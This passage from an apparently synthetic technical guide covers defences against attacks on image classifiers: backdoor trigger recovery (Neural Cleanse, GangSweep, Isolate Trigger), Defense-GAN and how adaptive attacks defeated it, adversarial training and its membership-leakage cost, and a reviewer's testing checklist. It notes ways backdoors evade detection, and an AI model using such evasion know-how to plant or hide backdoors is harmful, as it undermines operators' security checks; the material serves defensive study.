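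Trigger recovery examines the finished model instead, so it works with secure aggregation. Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the pattern may be a backdoor's trigger. GangSweep, which Liuwan Zhu and others proposed in 2020, replaces this search with a GAN.

1. For each class, the defender trains a generator to alter clean images so that the suspect model assigns them to that class.
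2. The defender compares the alterations. For an ordinary class they tend to vary from image to image, while for a backdoored class nearly the same change works on every image.
3. The defender adds the recovered trigger to clean images, keeps their correct labels and retrains the model to ignore it.

The defender's generator does much the same job as AdvGAN's. It can't detect label-flipping, which has no trigger. Varying triggers such as c-BaN's are harder to recover because they have no single pattern, and a natural property used as a trigger, such as a colour cast, may not look suspicious.

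Trigger recovery can also reconstruct an ordinary feature instead of the trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the model recognises faces, Neural Cleanse tends to reconstruct a person's face, because a picture of the target person also produces the target label. Some newer backdoors exploit this by making the trigger overlap with ordinary features, so a defence aimed only at small, separate patches would give false confidence against them. The paper's own method searches for changes that move an image away from its original class instead of towards a chosen one, and the researchers report that none of six kinds of attack evaded it.

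### Defense-GAN and adversarial training

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa proposed in 2018, tries to clean an input before classifying it. The defender trains a GAN on clean images, then searches for

z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖²

and classifies G(z*) instead of the input x. The generator has learned to make only normal images, so its closest match should show the same object without the attacker's perturbation. The defender doesn't need to retrain the classifier, but must run a search for every input and have a GAN that can reproduce the images well.

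Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested Defense-GAN later in 2018 with attacks designed for it. They found that the generator itself could make images that looked right and fooled the classifier, so even a perfect search for the closest generated image wouldn't remove every adversarial example. The actual search is imperfect and changes such images slightly, so they built a second attack. It ran each image through the defence but treated the cleaning step as if it did nothing when working out how to change the image. This attack succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST, which meant the defence still had some effect, but much less than its original tests had suggested.

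Adversarial training changes the classifier instead:

min_θ E[max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

In adversarial training, the inner step looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most for each training image x, and the outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to classify the altered image correctly. With ten-step PGD, each update takes about 11 gradient computations instead of one. AdvGAN lowered the accuracy of the MNIST challenge model, which was trained this way, only to 92.76% in the black-box contest, where the parameters were secret, and to 88.9% in a separate white-box test. Attackers knew how the organisers had trained the model, so this is better evidence of robustness than Defense-GAN's original results.

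Adversarial training protects only against perturbations like those used in training. It doesn't guarantee protection against larger changes or the newly generated images of Song, Kushman and colleagues. Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal also found in 2019 that adversarially trained models leaked more about membership than ordinary ones, so an operator who adds this defence should test for membership inference again.

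### An order of work for a reviewer

1. Establish access. List who can see individual updates, the global model, its predictions, and any published generator or discriminator, and who can upload updates or change training data. This rules out some attacks immediately.
2. Choose the outcome that would do harm, using the five classifying questions if the attack is unclear. For the hospitals, this might be a patient's identity, the content of a scan or a missed diagnosis.
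3. Run a baseline without a GAN. For membership inference, use the model's loss on members and non-members of the same class. For feature inference, try ordinary gradient inversion and also measure what the attacker could guess without the victim's updates. For poisoning, relabel real images, and for adversarial examples, run PGD. If the GAN attack does no better, the operator should deal with the simpler attack first.
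4. Test the defence against an attacker who knows it. Give the attacker the code and settings, and let them adapt the attack. Measure success as in step 3, with and without the defence, and report how much accuracy the defence costs.
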